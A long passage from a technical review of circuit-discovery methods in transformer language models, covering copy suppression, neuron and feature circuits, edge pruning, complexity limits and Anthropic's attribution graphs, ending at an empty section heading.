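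Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind do not establish whether a shared component reflects a shared procedure or is just needed for every task. Merullo and colleagues have a partial answer, because the Greater-Than and IOI circuits in GPT-2 small share almost no heads or behaviours. The findings also concern different parts of the model, since Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, while most of the components that Li and Subramani found in every circuit were MLP blocks.

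Tasks can also share components because they share an answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) finds that heads selected on symbolic prompts have some of the same effects on prompts in ordinary language. But both kinds of prompt ask for a yes or no, so the heads might be combining evidence or just helping to produce that kind of answer. The paper recommends against assuming either that heads will be reused in a new setting or that they won't. In Li and Subramani's results, the RelP circuits of the three multiple-choice tasks also overlap heavily.

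### One head on ordinary text

A label based on one or two tasks may not fit a component's behavior elsewhere, so McDougall and colleagues tried to describe everything head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does on text like the model's training data. This head is the negative name mover from the IOI circuit, and they call the mechanism described earlier "copy suppression".

Both halves of the mechanism, what the head writes and where it attends, were checked against the head's weights. If the head attends to a token, that token's logit should be among those it lowers most. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token was among the ten most reduced. If the model is about to predict a token, the head should attend to that token where it appears in the text. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the strongest match for a predicted token was the token itself.

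The researchers then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They let it use only the 5% of preceding tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. They scored the description by

share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed),

where divergence is the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions. This is how they arrived at the 76.9% given earlier. If removing the head's effect caused a divergence of 0.100, for example, keeping only copy suppression would reduce this to about 0.023. The description did better where the head mattered most, explaining 88.1% in the top hundredth of cases.

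McDougall and colleagues also use their broader description, copy suppression, to explain two findings that had looked separate. One study had called this kind of head a negative name mover, and another had found "anti-induction" heads that work against the continuation of repeated text. So a head that seems to have a different role in each task may have one role that the tasks are too narrow to reveal, and how many roles people count depends partly on how generally they describe them.

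The account does not predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly, and it leaves nearly a quarter of the head's effect unexplained. Five researchers also needed a whole paper to describe this one head out of 144, and Kissane and colleagues estimate that most of the others have no single main role.

### Circuits made of neurons

The next step for MLP blocks is to look inside them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that circuits of neurons can be small enough to be useful, contrary to a common belief. It uses the activations inside the block, just after the nonlinear function, and gets circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from the individual numbers in the block's output, which many earlier comparisons had used. The researchers think this is because the function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons.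 Nothing comparable encourages them to line up with the individual numbers in the output.

About 200 neurons selected with RelP were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. These circuits were about as small as those built from sparse-autoencoder features.

The researchers also traced how the instruction-tuned model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons, each already described by an AI system. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. Suppressing the "Texas" group,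 for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

This is good evidence that some neurons have roles people can state and test. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of those the search found, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Some labels also fit the group better than its individual members. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

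The 200-neuron circuit was found using one set of sentences and worked on others, which seems to conflict with the 3.9% consistency that Li and Subramani report. The large difference in circuit size between the two studies may explain this. Ten per cent of the neurons in Gemma-2-2B is about 24,000, and even the smallest circuits Li and Subramani tried, at 1%, would have about 2,400. A few hundred neurons could be essential on every example while thousands of less important ones change from one example to the next. The tasks and models also differ, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

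Low consistency may also reflect differences in the content of the examples. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI sentences left accuracy at 100%, but removing each sentence's own top-scoring features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from one sentence to the next. A model could follow the same steps every time and still use different features for "Mary" and "Lisa". A method that keeps only the recurring parts would discard the features that represent the answer.

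### Whether low specificity is a defect

Some of the overlap between tasks comes from the methods. In the two Gemma models, where EAP-IG returned almost only MLP blocks, the specificity gap for component circuits was about 1 point or less. RelP found more heads in the same models, and its gaps were about 13 points. But its gaps in the Llama and Qwen models were close to zero, so changing the method does not reliably reduce the overlap.

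Some of the overlap also comes from treating a whole MLP block as one component. Two tasks that use different neurons in the same block will have that block in both of their component circuits, even though their neuron circuits don't overlap there. Li and Subramani found this pattern for nearly every pair of tasks. The main exception was the two halves of ARC, which are closely related. For these blocks, low specificity results mostly from how researchers define the graph.

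But models may also reuse parts because the same operation is useful in many places. Li and Subramani raise this possibility and suggest that such reuse might help models generalise. A head that always attends to the previous token would belong in many circuits and so fail any test of specificity, yet it would be one of the easiest parts to explain. Researchers could describe it once and apply the description wherever the head appeared. Specificity matters more to someone who wants to remove or edit one behaviour without damaging others.

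If removing a component lowers accuracy on both addition and IOI, the component may perform one operation that both tasks need, it may contain separate machinery for each, or the rest of the model may depend on it for some unrelated reason. Removal alone cannot distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to propose a function and test it outside the original task, for example by redirecting the inhibition heads to the wrong colours or checking head 10.7 on ordinary text. No one has published a comparable test for the 14 MLP blocks that all six tasks share in Llama-3.2-3B.

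## What changes in larger and deeper models

Most of the circuits described so far come from GPT-2 small, which has only 117 million parameters. In a larger model, there are far more edges to search, the resulting circuit can be too long for a person to read, and the computation can take many more steps before the output. Better search methods help with the first problem but much less with the other two.

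### How fast the graph grows

An edge can join any component to any later one, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, has 1,056 components, while GPT-2 small has 156. That is about 7 times as many components and nearly 50 times as many edges.

The exact count depends on how researchers draw the graph. The totals in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) imply that all heads in a layer share a single input. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* counts only edges that end at a head. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* gives each component a separate node at every token position.

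| How the graph is drawn | GPT-2 small | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| One shared input for all heads in a layer | 2,041 | 43,993 (Qwen3-4B) |
| Only edges that end at a head | 10,296 | |
| One input for each head | 11,611 | 543,281 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Separate query, key and value inputs | 32,491 | 1,592,881 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Separate nodes at each token position (IOI) | about 590,000 | 25.7 million (Llama-3-8B) |

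The two figures for Llama-3.1-8B come from applying the GPT-2 small counting rules to its layers and heads. The same rules give 386,713 edges for Llama-3.2-1B, which matches the number Wu and Barez (2025) report in *Query Circuits*.

In round numbers, GPT-2 small has 10,000 edges and Llama-3.1-8B has a million. A circuit made of the top 5% would have 500 edges in GPT-2 small and 50,000 in Llama-3.1-8B. At a minute per edge, a person could inspect the smaller circuit in about a day, while the larger one would take about 20 working weeks.

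A circuit's share of the graph sometimes falls as models get larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that it fell from 30.9% of edges in Pythia-70m to 2.8% in Pythia-1.4b, although not steadily. But the larger model's graph has about 60 times as many edges by the rules above, so its circuit would still have about five times as many edges to read. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies how adding a vector to a model's activations changes whether it refuses requests. Its smallest faithful circuits had 900 edges in Gemma 2 2B, 13,500 in Llama 3.2 3B and 16,100 in Qwen 3 8B. These were 8–11% of the edges counted in each model, so the share hardly fell.

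### Searching a graph with millions of edges

ACDC would need over a million runs of the model to search Llama-3.1-8B, while EAP and EAP-IG need only a few per prompt. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead trained a number for each edge, called a mask, that determines whether the edge stays. The input to component *i* becomes

input(*i*) = Σ [ z_ji · (clean output of *j*) + (1 − z_ji) · (corrupted output of *j*) ], summed over every earlier component *j*.

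Component *i* receives the clean output of *j* when the mask z_ji is 1, the corrupted output when it is 0, and an equal blend when it is 0.5. The method keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts all the masks together by gradient descent. It minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty that pushes the masks towards a target number of removed edges, then rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

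Because the masks change together, the method can account for interactions between edges, which scoring edges one at a time cannot do. However, it needs more memory because each component receives its own blend of earlier outputs, so the program has to store every earlier output separately instead of keeping one running sum.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, using 200 examples and removing about 96.6% of the edges. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and had a divergence of 0.25. ACDC took over five hours and had a divergence of 0.92. EAP took 21 seconds but had a divergence of 3.47.

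"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" applies Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". The paper searches for one circuit using prompts with only an instruction and another using prompts with three worked examples.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, worked examples |
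|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with worked examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each search used 32 H100 graphics processors for about 35 hours. The circuits contain less than 0.04% of the model's edges, so a large model does not always need a circuit of 50,000 edges, a figure that comes from keeping a fixed share of a ranked list. However, the circuits match the model less closely than the accuracies suggest. Each circuit gave the model's answer on about 90% of the prompts used to find it, and each prompt had only two possible answers.

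Wu and Barez also found that a circuit can be large because of the search method. They looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering school and professional subjects. On astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the graph, before its circuits did better than random ones.

When the circuit found from a question failed, a circuit found from a paraphrase of that question sometimes worked on the original. A search method built on this observation recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question with 1.3% of the edges. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves about 5,000 edges to interpret for one question and about 40% of the performance unexplained.

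Many search methods have been tested little on larger models. Of the thirteen in the library by Seth and colleagues, seven have been validated only on IOI in GPT-2.

### What complexity theory rules out

No search described here is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that guaranteeing this is computationally intractable in general. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which resemble a transformer's MLP blocks, and treated each neuron as a node.

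One of their queries asks for a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. Trying every subset is hopeless, since even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. The query is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Many related queries are at least as hard:

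| What the researcher asks for | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a harder class |
| A limited set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited set whose patching switches the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited set that overlaps every circuit able to reproduce the output | NP-hard | NP-hard |
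| A circuit of any size that reproduces the output, plus one neuron it cannot lose | Polynomial time | Open |

Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit is small. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can even guarantee finding a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

The last query is easy because a researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a working circuit, and the neuron whose removal caused the change is essential to it. A network of 1,000 neurons needs at most 1,000 tests. But the rest of the circuit may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC is well suited to this easier problem, which would help explain why its circuits contain edges they don't need.

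These theorems describe the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to search than the hardest network of its size. Researchers can also translate the NP-complete queries into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well in practice. The proofs require a circuit to give exactly the same output as the network, whereas circuit researchers usually accept an approximate match. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work, but the experiments so far make them doubt that real networks are structured in a way that makes the search easier.

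For understanding a behaviour, it hardly matters if a circuit has a few more neurons than the smallest possible one. It is more serious if the circuit matches the model only on the tested inputs, because finding one that matches on all possible inputs is a harder problem.

### How much of a large circuit people have read

Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted one small piece of the CodeLlama circuit, made up of two heads. In an expression such as "True and False", a head in layer 8 attends from "and" to the "True" before it. A head in layer 10 then attends from "False" back to "and" and reads the first head's output there. Together, the two heads gather everything needed to evaluate the expression.

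The attention pattern stays the same when a longer expression in brackets replaces "True". The researchers conjecture that the model computes a tentative value for the bracketed part, continues processing, and checks that value later. They didn't test this with interventions, and they left the rest of the circuit for future work.

Researchers have been able to study larger models by looking only at the last stage of a computation. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues examined Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each. They used MMLU questions with answers labelled A to D. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a version with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The researchers studied how the large model gets from the right answer to its letter,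 and left aside how it knows the answer.

They searched for the parts that write the letter as follows:

1. On 128 questions, they measured how much each head and MLP block directly raised the logit of the right letter compared with the average of the four letters.
2. They kept the 45 components that supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. These were 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks.
3. They patched in all 45 from a question with a different right answer. The patched model mostly gave the letter that was right for that other question.

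The method that had worked on GPT-2 small's 144 heads also worked on more than 5,000. The researchers then sorted the heads by where they attend. One group, the "correct letter" heads, attends from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copies that letter to the output. Other heads attend to one fixed letter, or to all four letters about equally.

Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of a correct letter head to three dimensions to find out how it picks the label. This did not noticeably harm the head's performance. The keys of the four labels form a tetrahedron in this space, and the query points in roughly the same direction as the key of the correct label. This suggested that the space encodes an item's position in a list, so that a query for the third item matches the third label.

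If that explanation were complete, the head should work just as well with other labels. The researchers changed the prompts and patched in the compressed queries and keys from a question with a different answer. They measured how much of the improvement in loss (the penalty for giving the right letter a low probability) the patch recovered.

| Change to the prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no opening sentence | No significant difference |
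| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | A third to a half of the loss recovered |
| Numbers 1 to 4 | The model itself did the task poorly, and the heads seemed not to contribute |

With random letters, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the usual directions but were shorter, so the three dimensions seem to combine position in a list with something specific to A, B, C and D. If the researchers had tested only ordinary questions, "nth item" would have looked like a complete explanation, and no amount of patching on those questions would have shown that it was incomplete.

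Studies from 2026 have assigned roles to heads in other large models, with similar limits. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a statistical test to identify heads with significant effects in models as large as Llama-3.1-70B, but that part of the work locates the heads without explaining what they do.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and several Qwen models. It distinguishes heads that read a rule, its condition or a fact from heads that determine what follows. To keep the picture readable, it shows only the top five heads for each role and the ten strongest connections for each reasoning step. Even so, three of the heads it names read all three kinds of information. The overlap is mainly among the reading heads in Llama and among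 the heads that determine what follows in the Qwen models.

An explanation may also fail to carry over to another model. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports that its explanation of how Gemma matches queries with keys to track objects does not hold for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The comparison is tentative because the Llama model may be weak at the task.

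Size may not be what matters most, however. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia models with Qwen2.5 models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5, several heads share the same keys and values, as they do in many recent models. Venkatesh counted how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to destroy 80% of the performance:

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
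|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated sequences | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that sharing keys and values concentrates circuits and could make large models easier to study. But removing a few parts can break a behaviour that many parts produce. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both IOI and facts is in the first layer, where damage can spread to every later layer. That head may be a bottleneck for many tasks rather than a compact mechanism for any one. The two model families also differ in training, as Venkatesh acknowledges.

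### Following a chain of heads

Even a circuit with few parts can be hard to follow if those parts act through one another. Lieberum and colleagues propose such a chain in Chinchilla, although they did not confirm every step. A content gatherer head, like those in the coloured-objects circuit, moves information about the right answer to the end of the prompt. A correct letter head uses that information to find the label and copy the letter. A later "amplification" head strengthens the information already there.

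Suppose the letter head adds 2.0 to the right letter's logit, and the amplifier adds half of whatever the letter head wrote. With these invented numbers, patching each head from a question with a different answer would give:

| Head | Direct effect on the logit | Total effect, including later heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherer | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Letter head | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Amplifier | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 7.0 |

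The gatherer writes nothing useful to the output, but the chain's whole contribution depends on it. The total effects add up to more than twice the 3.0 that the chain contributes, because the same contribution is counted again for each head it passes through. A list ranked by total effect would place the gatherer and the letter head level, without showing that the gatherer works through the letter head.

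In the real model, head 18 in layer 24 behaves like this gatherer, with a total effect far larger than its direct effect. The two components with the largest direct effects have much smaller total effects, and the researchers could not satisfactorily explain why.

The letter head's role also depends on the gatherer. Its weights copy whichever label its query selects. If it receives the gatherer's output from a question whose answer is B, it copies "B", even if the current question has a different answer. Someone who studied the letter head alone might conclude that it works out the answer, when it only converts an answer into a letter. A mistake about the gatherer therefore leads to mistakes in explaining the heads after it. If each step's explanation had a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, a chain of three would be right 73% of the time and a chain of ten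 only 35%.

The number of possible paths also grows quickly. The gatherer can affect the output directly, through the letter head, through the amplifier, or through both in turn, which makes four paths. Each extra head doubles the number if it has its own layer between the gatherer and the output, so the first of ten heads in successive layers would have 512. If researchers also distinguish whether information enters a head through its query, key or value, the four paths become 16.

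In each layer, a path from the embedding to the output can pass through one attention head or none, and then pass through the MLP block or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 choices per layer in GPT-2 small and 33 × 2 = 66 in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 10¹⁷ paths through the first model and 10⁵⁸ through the second. Nearly all of these paths presumably carry nothing important, but a list of edges does not show which ones do. In the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia-410m, 88.7% of edges skipped at least one layer, so the order of the layers is only a rough guide to the steps.

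Researchers can sometimes recover the broad order of a model's steps. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) examines questions that require two facts, where the first supplies the subject of the second. Among 54 influential heads, those that mainly affected the intermediate fact had a median layer of 23, and those that mainly affected the final answer had a median layer of 31. This fits a two-stage computation, but 31 of the 54 heads contributed to both stages. Existing attribution graphs for production models trace longer chains and use learned features instead of heads.

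A model that writes out its reasoning can also compute its answer in a way that a search on direct answers would miss. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studies models that process images as well as text. In Gemma-4-26B, zeroing the three attention heads most important for matching by relation reduced the accuracy of direct answers to chance. When the model reasoned in words first, with those heads still zeroed, its accuracy returned to 100%. Each word it writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers, so the model can spread the computation over several passes. The circuit for the direct answer may therefore not be the one that produces the reasoned answer.

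## Replacing components with features, or training sparser models

Finding circuits faster doesn't help much if their components each do many unrelated jobs, so some researchers have changed the components. Some express an existing model's activations in terms of learned features and trace the circuit between those features. Others train a new model in which most weights are zero, which makes its own neurons and connections easier to interpret.

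### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Several of the earlier results used features from sparse autoencoders. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a library for finding circuits of features, describe such a network with two equations. For an activation *h*, it computes

*z* = f(W_enc *h* + b_enc)

*ĥ* = W_dec *z* + b_dec.

The function f removes negative values, so each number in *z* gives the strength of one feature. The second equation rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the features' directions. There are many more features than dimensions, often 32 times as many or more. Training then minimises

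loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ · (sum of the numbers in *z*).

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the other term penalises using many features. The weight λ sets the balance between them. In the earlier example of three colours stored in two neurons, red and green together gave the vector (0.5, 0.87). Describing it as "red 1, green 1" gives an error of 0 and a feature total of 2. Using no features gives an error of 1 and a total of 0. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.2 and 1, so the accurate description is better. With λ = 1, they are 2 and 1, so the network gets a lower loss by discarding both colours.

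An autoencoder describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its features stand in for the computation inside the block. This makes the edges between features easy to calculate. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, give the effect of one feature on a later one through the residual stream as

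(activation of the earlier feature) × (its output direction · the later feature's input direction).

If the activation is 2.0 and the dot product is 0.3, the edge's value is 0.6. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. With autoencoder features, the MLP block's nonlinear function lies between the two features, so researchers have to estimate the effect of one on the other by ablation or from gradients.

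Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP block in layer ℓ is

*ŷ*(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(*k* → ℓ) *a*(*k*), summed over layers *k* = 1 to ℓ,

where *a*(*k*) holds the activations of the features that read from layer *k*. The loss again combines squared error with a sparsity penalty. This penalty applies a tanh function to each feature's strength. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature costs little more than a moderately strong one, and the penalty roughly counts the active features.

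A cross-layer transcoder shortens the circuit because its features can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with features in the first layer.

### Circuits of autoencoder features

Marks and colleagues (2024) built sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are autoencoder features from different points in the model. They estimated each feature's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the metric, much as edge attribution patching does for components, and estimated the edges similarly. They applied the method to subject–verb agreement and gender bias. Feature nodes are easier to label than heads, but there are far more of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight-sparse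 transformers have interpretable circuits* that the method needs thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain behaviour.

A small replication in GPT-2 small had a negative result. For each of five prompts, the researchers looked at the feature with the most influence just before the output and checked which tokens it promoted. These tokens matched the model's top prediction for two prompts: a closing bracket after "Copyright (C", and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". They did not match for the other three. For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the feature promoted the surnames of various Michaels, which is close to "Jordan". For "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", the feature promoted computer code.

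Even in the two successful cases, the features further upstream did not help. In each case, two of the three strongest upstream features had no clear meaning, and the third promoted casual exclamations. Two of the three were the same for both prompts, although the model was about to produce a bracket after one and "question" after the other.

Five prompts in one small model can't show that sparse feature circuits fail in general. The replication's author suspects that the problem comes from chaining features that each approximate a single point in the model, and thinks cross-layer methods do better, citing Anthropic's account of addition. That may be right, but the replication did not try cross-layer features in GPT-2 small. Anthropic's work also had other differences, including a much larger set of features and a lot of grouping by hand.

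### How an attribution graph is made

Anthropic's method explains one output token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues developed it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model released in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features. The result is the replacement model.
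3. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the replacement model's attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values from that run. For each MLP output, add an error node equal to the difference between the true output and the transcoder's prediction.
4. Calculate the edges. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes.
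5. Prune the graph. Score each node by its influence on the output along all paths, and keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, along with their most important edges.
6. Label the remaining features by looking at text on which they are active and at the tokens they promote. Group features with similar roles into "supernodes".
7. Test the account by suppressing or strengthening groups of features in the original model.

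The error nodes make the replacement model's output on the prompt identical to the original model's, so this agreement is not evidence that the features explain anything. Without the error nodes and the fixed attention patterns, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model matched the original's top token on only 50% of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues show what is lost with different amounts of pruning for one prompt that asked for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

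| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Grouping features involves judgement. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the initial "D" mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. They tried automatic clustering, but none of the methods produced all the groupings they needed. *ADAG* (2026) has since automated this step.

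### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" and found two main routes. In the first, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which promotes a sum ending in 5. The two routes combine to give 95.

The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in an addition table. The researchers explain that the model needs such a step because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If one feature responded to every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the contributions from 1, 4, 2 and 3 would have a positive total. But the same four contributions also make up the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would have to respond to at least one of those pairs, and neither adds up to 5. The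 model therefore can't get from the two numbers to a general "sum is 5" feature in a single step.

To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features to the opposite of their normal values. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would predict. The graph predicted which route each intervention would disrupt, but not always the exact answer.

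*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same "6 + 9" feature was also active in text that contains no sums. In one example, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence for the label than more tests on addition problems would be, because it shows that the feature does the same job in a very different context. When asked how it had solved the addition problem, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, but the graph shows a different method.

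The account is broadly consistent with the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models, and it adds how the heuristics connect. Unlike most tasks, arithmetic let the researchers plot what each feature does in every case, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Before they made these plots, they labelled features from examples of ordinary text and made numerous mistakes, such as taking the "6 + 9" feature for a general "sum ends in 5" feature. They expect mislabelling to be worse for a subject such as refusals, where no one can list all the cases.

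### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to quantify. They published only successes, and even in those, they say, the graphs captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in an hour or two, before testing it. Researchers at five organisations have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, and the library by Hanna and colleagues can trace graphs in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

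Ameisen and colleagues discuss seven limitations:

- The graphs do not explain why attention heads attend where they do.
- Error nodes have no explanation. On a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.
- The graphs show only active features, although a feature's absence can matter. Haiku answers questions about Michael Jordan partly because other features switch off its "can't answer" features.
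- Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.
- Features are often too specific. Haiku completed twelve different prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.
- Connections that hold across all prompts are hard to read.
- The replacement model may reach the same result by a different mechanism.

The failure to explain attention patterns is a serious gap for the behaviours in this report. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that a head retrieved it by attending to what had followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the letter B reaching the output, but not how the model identified B as the right answer. As with relevance patching, fixing the attention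 patterns would hide the main effect of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), an earlier study of features in the IOI circuit, likewise made the graph linear only for the MLP blocks and the information that heads move.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by explaining attention patterns in terms of pairs of features, one at each of the two positions, and adding the results to the graphs. Gao and colleagues call this progress but say it does not usually yield simple circuits, because the computation is spread across many heads.

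The trouble with connections across prompts is interference. Millions of features write to the same residual stream, so almost any two overlap somewhat in direction, and a large calculated weight can join two features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filtered out such connections by counting pairs more heavily when both features are active on the same text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that the result then depends on which text researchers use.

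### Whether the replacement works like the original

A replacement model could match every activation of the original model and still compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by applying the same perturbations to both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about nearby steps but are less reliable for long chains.

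The interventions on particular prompts also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. The researchers hold attention fixed during these tests, which makes a direct edge between two features almost certain to pass. They usually report the layer setting that had the largest effect. The informative results are the indirect effects and the changes in the model's answer, such as from 95 to 98.

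Cross-layer features may introduce their own errors. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a conference in 2026, studies a toy model that computes logical functions in known steps. It finds that the transcoder can rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits. In an invented example, a model has to decide whether an odd number of three inputs are 1. It could compare the first two inputs, then compare the result with the third. A transcoder could instead learn four features, one for each combination with an odd number of 1s, that all write the answer directly. The outputs would be identical, but the graph wouldn't show the first comparison. This is possible because cross-layer features can skip layers, which also made the Copenhagen graph shorter. The toy result doesn't show how often this happens in a language model, but it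 is a reason to doubt that cross-layer features are better in every respect.

The neuron circuits in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features, and they have no reconstruction error because they need no trained replacement. Ameisen and colleagues kept only neurons above an activation threshold and found that cross-layer features did better on all their measures of graph quality and interpretability. The two studies selected neurons differently, so their results don't show whether neurons or features are the better choice. Using cross-layer features also requires training a cross-layer transcoder, which Anthropic estimates would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics processor for a model with 9 billion parameters.

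### Models with few connections

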